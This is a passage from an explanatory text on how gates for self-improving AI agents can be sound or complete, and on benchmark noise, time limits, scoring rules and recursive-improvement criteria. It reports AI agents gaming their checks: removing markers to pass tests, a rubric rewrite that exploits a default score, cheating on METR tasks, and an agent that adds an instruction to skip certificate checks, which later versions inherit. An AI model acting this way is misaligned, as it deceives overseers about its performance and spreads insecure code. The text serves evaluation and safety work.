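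Wang and colleagues also prove that anyone who knew the true value of each clade could reproduce the original Gödel machine's decisions exactly, provided that only the final version's score counts, tests can be repeated under identical conditions, each modification uses one unit of a fixed budget, and proofs use none of it. But utility here means the benchmark pass rate, so judging an agent by its descendants does not protect against gaming. The agent that removed the markers would probably have had children without markers too, and the whole clade would have scored well.

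### Why no automatic gate is perfect

If its axioms are right, the Gödel machine never accepts a bad change, but it rejects good ones that it can't prove are improvements. A benchmark test accepts more of the good changes, but also some bad ones. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Self-Improvement Problem* whether any automatic test could avoid both errors.

They treat every version as a program and give it a true score J, which nobody need be able to compute. A gate V takes the old program p and the candidate q, and it must always finish with a verdict. Moser and colleagues define two properties:

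- V is sound if it accepts q only when J(q) > J(p).
- V is complete if it accepts q whenever J(q) > J(p).

A simple score is enough for the proof. Let J be 1 for a program that prints 1 and stops, and 0 for any other program, including one that runs forever. Suppose that some gate V always finishes and is both sound and complete.

1. Take as the old program p one that prints 0, so that J(p) = 0.
2. Write a candidate q that runs V on the pair (p, q), which means that it asks for the verdict on itself.
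3. If V accepts, q prints 0. If V rejects, q prints 1.
4. Suppose V accepts. Then q prints 0 and scores no higher than p, so V has accepted a useless change and isn't sound.
5. Suppose V rejects. Then q prints 1 and beats p, so V has turned down a real improvement and isn't complete.

V has to do one or the other, so no such gate exists. Step 2 requires q to contain its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program can be written. Because V always finishes, q always finishes too.

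The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as we can find one program that scores higher than another. Letting the gate flip coins doesn't help. If a gate errs with probability at most one third and stops on every sequence of flips, a computer can check every sequence and calculate the exact chance that the gate accepts. Accepting whenever that chance is at least a half would give a deterministic gate that is sound and complete, which is impossible. Hiding the gate makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists.

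The problem remains even if the procedure need not judge every candidate and only has to return one improvement from a list of proposals that contains one. The list can consist of one trick candidate and endless copies of the old program. The trick candidate prints 0 if the procedure picks it and 1 if it doesn't, so the procedure either picks a useless candidate or misses the only improvement.

### What time limits restore

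The guarantee holds again if the gate works within limits. Moser and colleagues fix the number of proposals, the time for producing each one and the time T for which a candidate may run. The procedure tries the proposals in turn and returns the first that beats the old version within T. It always finishes, any candidate it returns beats the old version on the time-limited score, and it finds such a candidate whenever the allowed proposals include one.

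The trick candidate fails here because it has to run the procedure to compute its own verdict. The procedure lets each candidate run for up to time T, so running the whole procedure takes longer than T. The trick candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

This guarantee covers only the time-limited score, and Moser and colleagues construct a series of versions to show how badly that score can mislead. The starting version solves all ten tasks, but none within the time limit. Each update speeds up one task enough to meet the limit but causes another to fail.

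| Accepted updates | Solved in time (the gate's score) | Solved too late | Wrong | Solved in all (the true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate applies its rule correctly five times in a row, and its score rises from 0 to 5 while the true score falls from 10 to 5. None of the checks for a drifting judge would detect this loss, because no version tries to deceive the gate and the gate's criterion never changes. A test with a longer limit would detect it. Moser and colleagues recommend a fixed, short limit for each round and occasional re-evaluation with a longer one. It is still an open question how fast such losses can grow if the proposals adapt to the timing of the longer tests.

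The impossibility proof is a worst-case result. It rules out a gate that is right about every possible candidate, but not one that is right about nearly all the candidates a real loop produces. The paper describes its result for gates as close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, which establishes that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what other programs do. It lists its contributions as the explicit candidate that defeats the gate, the extension to searching a list, and the limits under which guarantees return.

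Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. The Gödel machine is a useful compromise that favors soundness, but Moser and colleagues show that any gate of its type misses infinitely many real improvements. To prove that a new program beats an old one that scores 0, the machine has to prove that the old one will never print 1. For some programs that never print 1, no such proof exists.

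The proof also doesn't apply to gates that consult people, because a person is not a program that always halts with a computable answer. Human review might therefore do better, but the proof doesn't show that it would. Reviewers get tired, change their standards and can't read every line of code.

For most loops, the time-limited example is the more practical warning. Real gates already use time limits and a finite number of candidates, so the trick candidate can't defeat them. But they can still miss losses that occur after the time limit, and these losses can happen without self-reference.

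### When luck passes the gate

Benchmarks are also noisy. Suppose two versions attempt the same 200 tasks. The new one solves 20 that the old one failed and fails 10 that the old one solved, so its score is five percentage points higher. If the change made no difference, each of those 30 tasks would be equally likely to favor either version, and a split at least as good as 20 to 10 would come up 4.9% of the time. The new version therefore only just passes a significance test at the 5% level, which a useless change passes one time in 20.

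A loop tries many changes, and a test that passes a useless change one time in 20 will pass about five out of 100 useless changes. If the tests are independent, the chance that none passes is 0.95^100, or 0.6%. If 10 of 100 changes are useful and the test detects half of those, five useful changes pass along with four or five of the 90 useless ones, so nearly half of the accepted changes are useless.

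A designer could tighten the test to the 0.05% level, which keeps the chance of even one false acceptance in 100 tries below 5%. But a gain would then have to be twice as large relative to the noise to pass, and detecting the same improvement as often as before would take about four times as many tasks. Retesting only the changes that pass the original test, on new tasks, usually requires less testing. About one in 20 of the useless changes would pass again. The second test should use more tasks than the first, or it will also reject many useful changes.

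Testing on new tasks matters because a change that happens to suit one set of tasks will suit the same set again, so repeating the old test removes only part of the luck. Over many rounds, the loop accumulates changes that suit its test set. The set therefore becomes a less reliable measure of improvement, like any other check used for selection, even if no version trains on it.

In an extreme case where 80 versions all had a true pass rate of 30% and each attempted its own 50 tasks, the best would score about 46% on average, purely by luck. Real versions share tasks and code, so luck makes their scores differ less. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot run, the best version solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks that had guided the search but 30.7% of the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both (14.0% and 14.2%), so the 50 tasks weren't simply easier. The gain was therefore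 24 points on the 50 tasks but 16.5 on the full benchmark. Luck probably explains part of that difference. Tuning may explain some as well, because every parent had read the logs of its own failures on those tasks.

Gates in commercial use can be looser than this. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that rewrites the instructions of agents that review contracts. A change must first pass mechanical checks and be approved by a separate model, which cannot overrule those checks. The system then keeps the change if the pass rate on its training cases does not fall. Because it keeps ties, more than half of changes that neither help nor harm get through this last stage. The system also raises a warning when the pass rate rises on training cases but not on reserved cases. This warning is sensible, but Wahi's test suites have between 9 and 100 cases, and on sets that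 small it will often go off by chance.

### Fresh tests and larger evaluations

Test tasks become less reliable as they are reused, but a designer can slow this by dividing the available tasks in advance. The designer uses one set in every round and holds the rest in reserve in several batches. Each batch is used to decide only a fixed number of acceptances before it joins the regular set. Both the old and the new version should attempt every fresh batch, because batches may differ in difficulty and scores from different batches can't be fairly compared.

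Larger evaluations every few rounds can then cover what the everyday gate leaves out:

- A longer time limit, which exposes losses like those in the ten-task example.
- More tasks, so that smaller differences become visible.
- A comparison with a version from many rounds ago. If a gate tolerates a fall of one point to allow for noise, a loop can lose 20 points in 20 rounds without a single rejection.
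- Qualities that the benchmark doesn't score, such as security or whether people can still read the code.

Staged testing, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, reduces the amount of testing by running long tests only on versions that do well on short ones. It saves the most when bad versions fail early. However, a version that does poorly on the short tests never reaches the long ones, even if it would have done well on them. Running the full evaluation on a few low scorers would show how often this happens.

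### How the scoring rule decides the verdict

A gate's decision can also depend on a rule that nobody thought of as part of the test. Wahi describes an early prototype in which one model, the judge, rated software from 1 to 5, and another rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without any ratings, and the program that read its answers filled in a 3 for each missing rating. The constant 3s were closer to the reference scores on average than the judge's earlier scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the gate promoted the broken version.

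If the program had counted a missing rating as a failure, the gate would have rejected the same rewrite.

Cheating raises the same problem on a much larger scale. METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest. METR didn't consider these figures robust.

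Such a choice can decide whether a new version passes the gate. Suppose the old version solves 46 of 100 tasks without cheating, while the new one solves 40 without cheating, cheats on 20 and fails 40.

| Attempts with cheating count as | New version | Old version | Which version wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 40% | 46% | Old |
| Nothing, and are left out | 50% (40 of 80) | 46% | New |
| Successes | 60% | 46% | New |

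How to score cheating attempts depends on the decision. When deciding whether to accept a new version, the team should normally count cheating as failure, because later rounds would otherwise build on a version that has learned to cheat. Someone estimating what a model might be capable of has a reason to look at the higher scores from other rules too, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. Excluding the cheating attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on hard tasks. The team should always choose the rule before seeing the scores and report the number of cheating attempts separately.

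### Whether the improving process has improved

All these gates test whether a version is better at its task. Someone running a loop may also want to know whether the loop has become better at producing improvements. A rising score doesn't show this, because a fixed procedure can produce better and better agents.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents improve themselves by writing code, so Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. The weak correlations that Wang and colleagues found are a reason to doubt this even within coding. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that the assumption is less plausible for agents that work on something other than code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the procedure for choosing what to change in an agent is fixed and handmade, while *Hyperagents* makes it part of the program that the agent may edit.

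There is some evidence for the assumption. Zhang and colleagues also ran their system with the original agent making all the modifications, so better agents never modified themselves. The agents improved early on, but the gains soon tapered off, and the full system did better in the end. The comparison rightly varies which agent makes the modifications, but it covers whole runs, in which the two improvers soon worked on different code, so it can't show how much better any particular agent had become at making modifications.

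Three works from 2026 propose more exact criteria. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, defines recursive gain by the work it takes to improve. A system's gain is positive if the successor it helps create needs less work for another improvement of similar size, or achieves a bigger one with the same resources and information. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue along a chain of systems, each of which helps produce the next.

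Faster progress alone does not meet this definition. If a laboratory doubles its computing power and gets its next improvement in two thirds of the time, that improvement took a third more work than the last. Sunehag cites economists who found that research effort rose while research productivity fell across a range of industries. The answer can also depend on whether human or machine work is counted. When agents take over programming from researchers, human effort per improvement may fall while machine computation per improvement rises.

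Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, propose a controlled comparison that they call paired continuations. In outline, a team could run one like this:

1. Save the current version and make two identical copies.
2. Let the old improving procedure work on one copy and the revised procedure on the other, with equal budgets.
3. Test both results on the same outside tasks, which neither procedure can see or change.
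4. Repeat from several starting versions, because a single pair may differ by luck.

Suppose the starting version scores 50%, and 100 hours of work bring it to 54% under the old procedure and 58% under the new one. The revision then appears to add four points per 100 hours. Pu and colleagues want the total resources used to be accounted for separately. If the revision itself took 300 hours, a fair comparison would give the old procedure 400 hours and check whether it reaches 58%. Even if the new procedure is better, the revision may not have been worth those 300 hours unless enough later rounds use it.

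Step 3 needs the outside tasks because, if the revised procedure can also alter the gate, a higher acceptance score may only mean that the gate has become easier to pass. Pu and colleagues cite a study in which acceptance scores rose while correctness by an external measure fell.

Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, also require that what a system keeps from earlier improvements make its next revision better, and that the part that does the revising then use what it has gained to help produce its own next improvement. A single set of paired continuations can test only the first condition. To test the second, the team would have to use the old and the revised procedure to each revise the improver again, then compare the two resulting improvers in the same way.

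Luo and colleagues applied this standard to research on robots. The studies they review show robots getting better at tasks, learning later tasks more easily and improving their learning procedures, but none has isolated a gain due to recursion. Luo and colleagues propose a two-round experiment to look for such a gain. It would be hard to run on robots because every trial takes time and wears out the hardware, and a damaged object can't be restored from a saved copy.

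A revised improver also needs checks on more than capability, because its faults can spread to every version it makes. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on *Hyperagents*, in which some benchmark tasks used security certificates that ordinary checks would reject. The improving agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.
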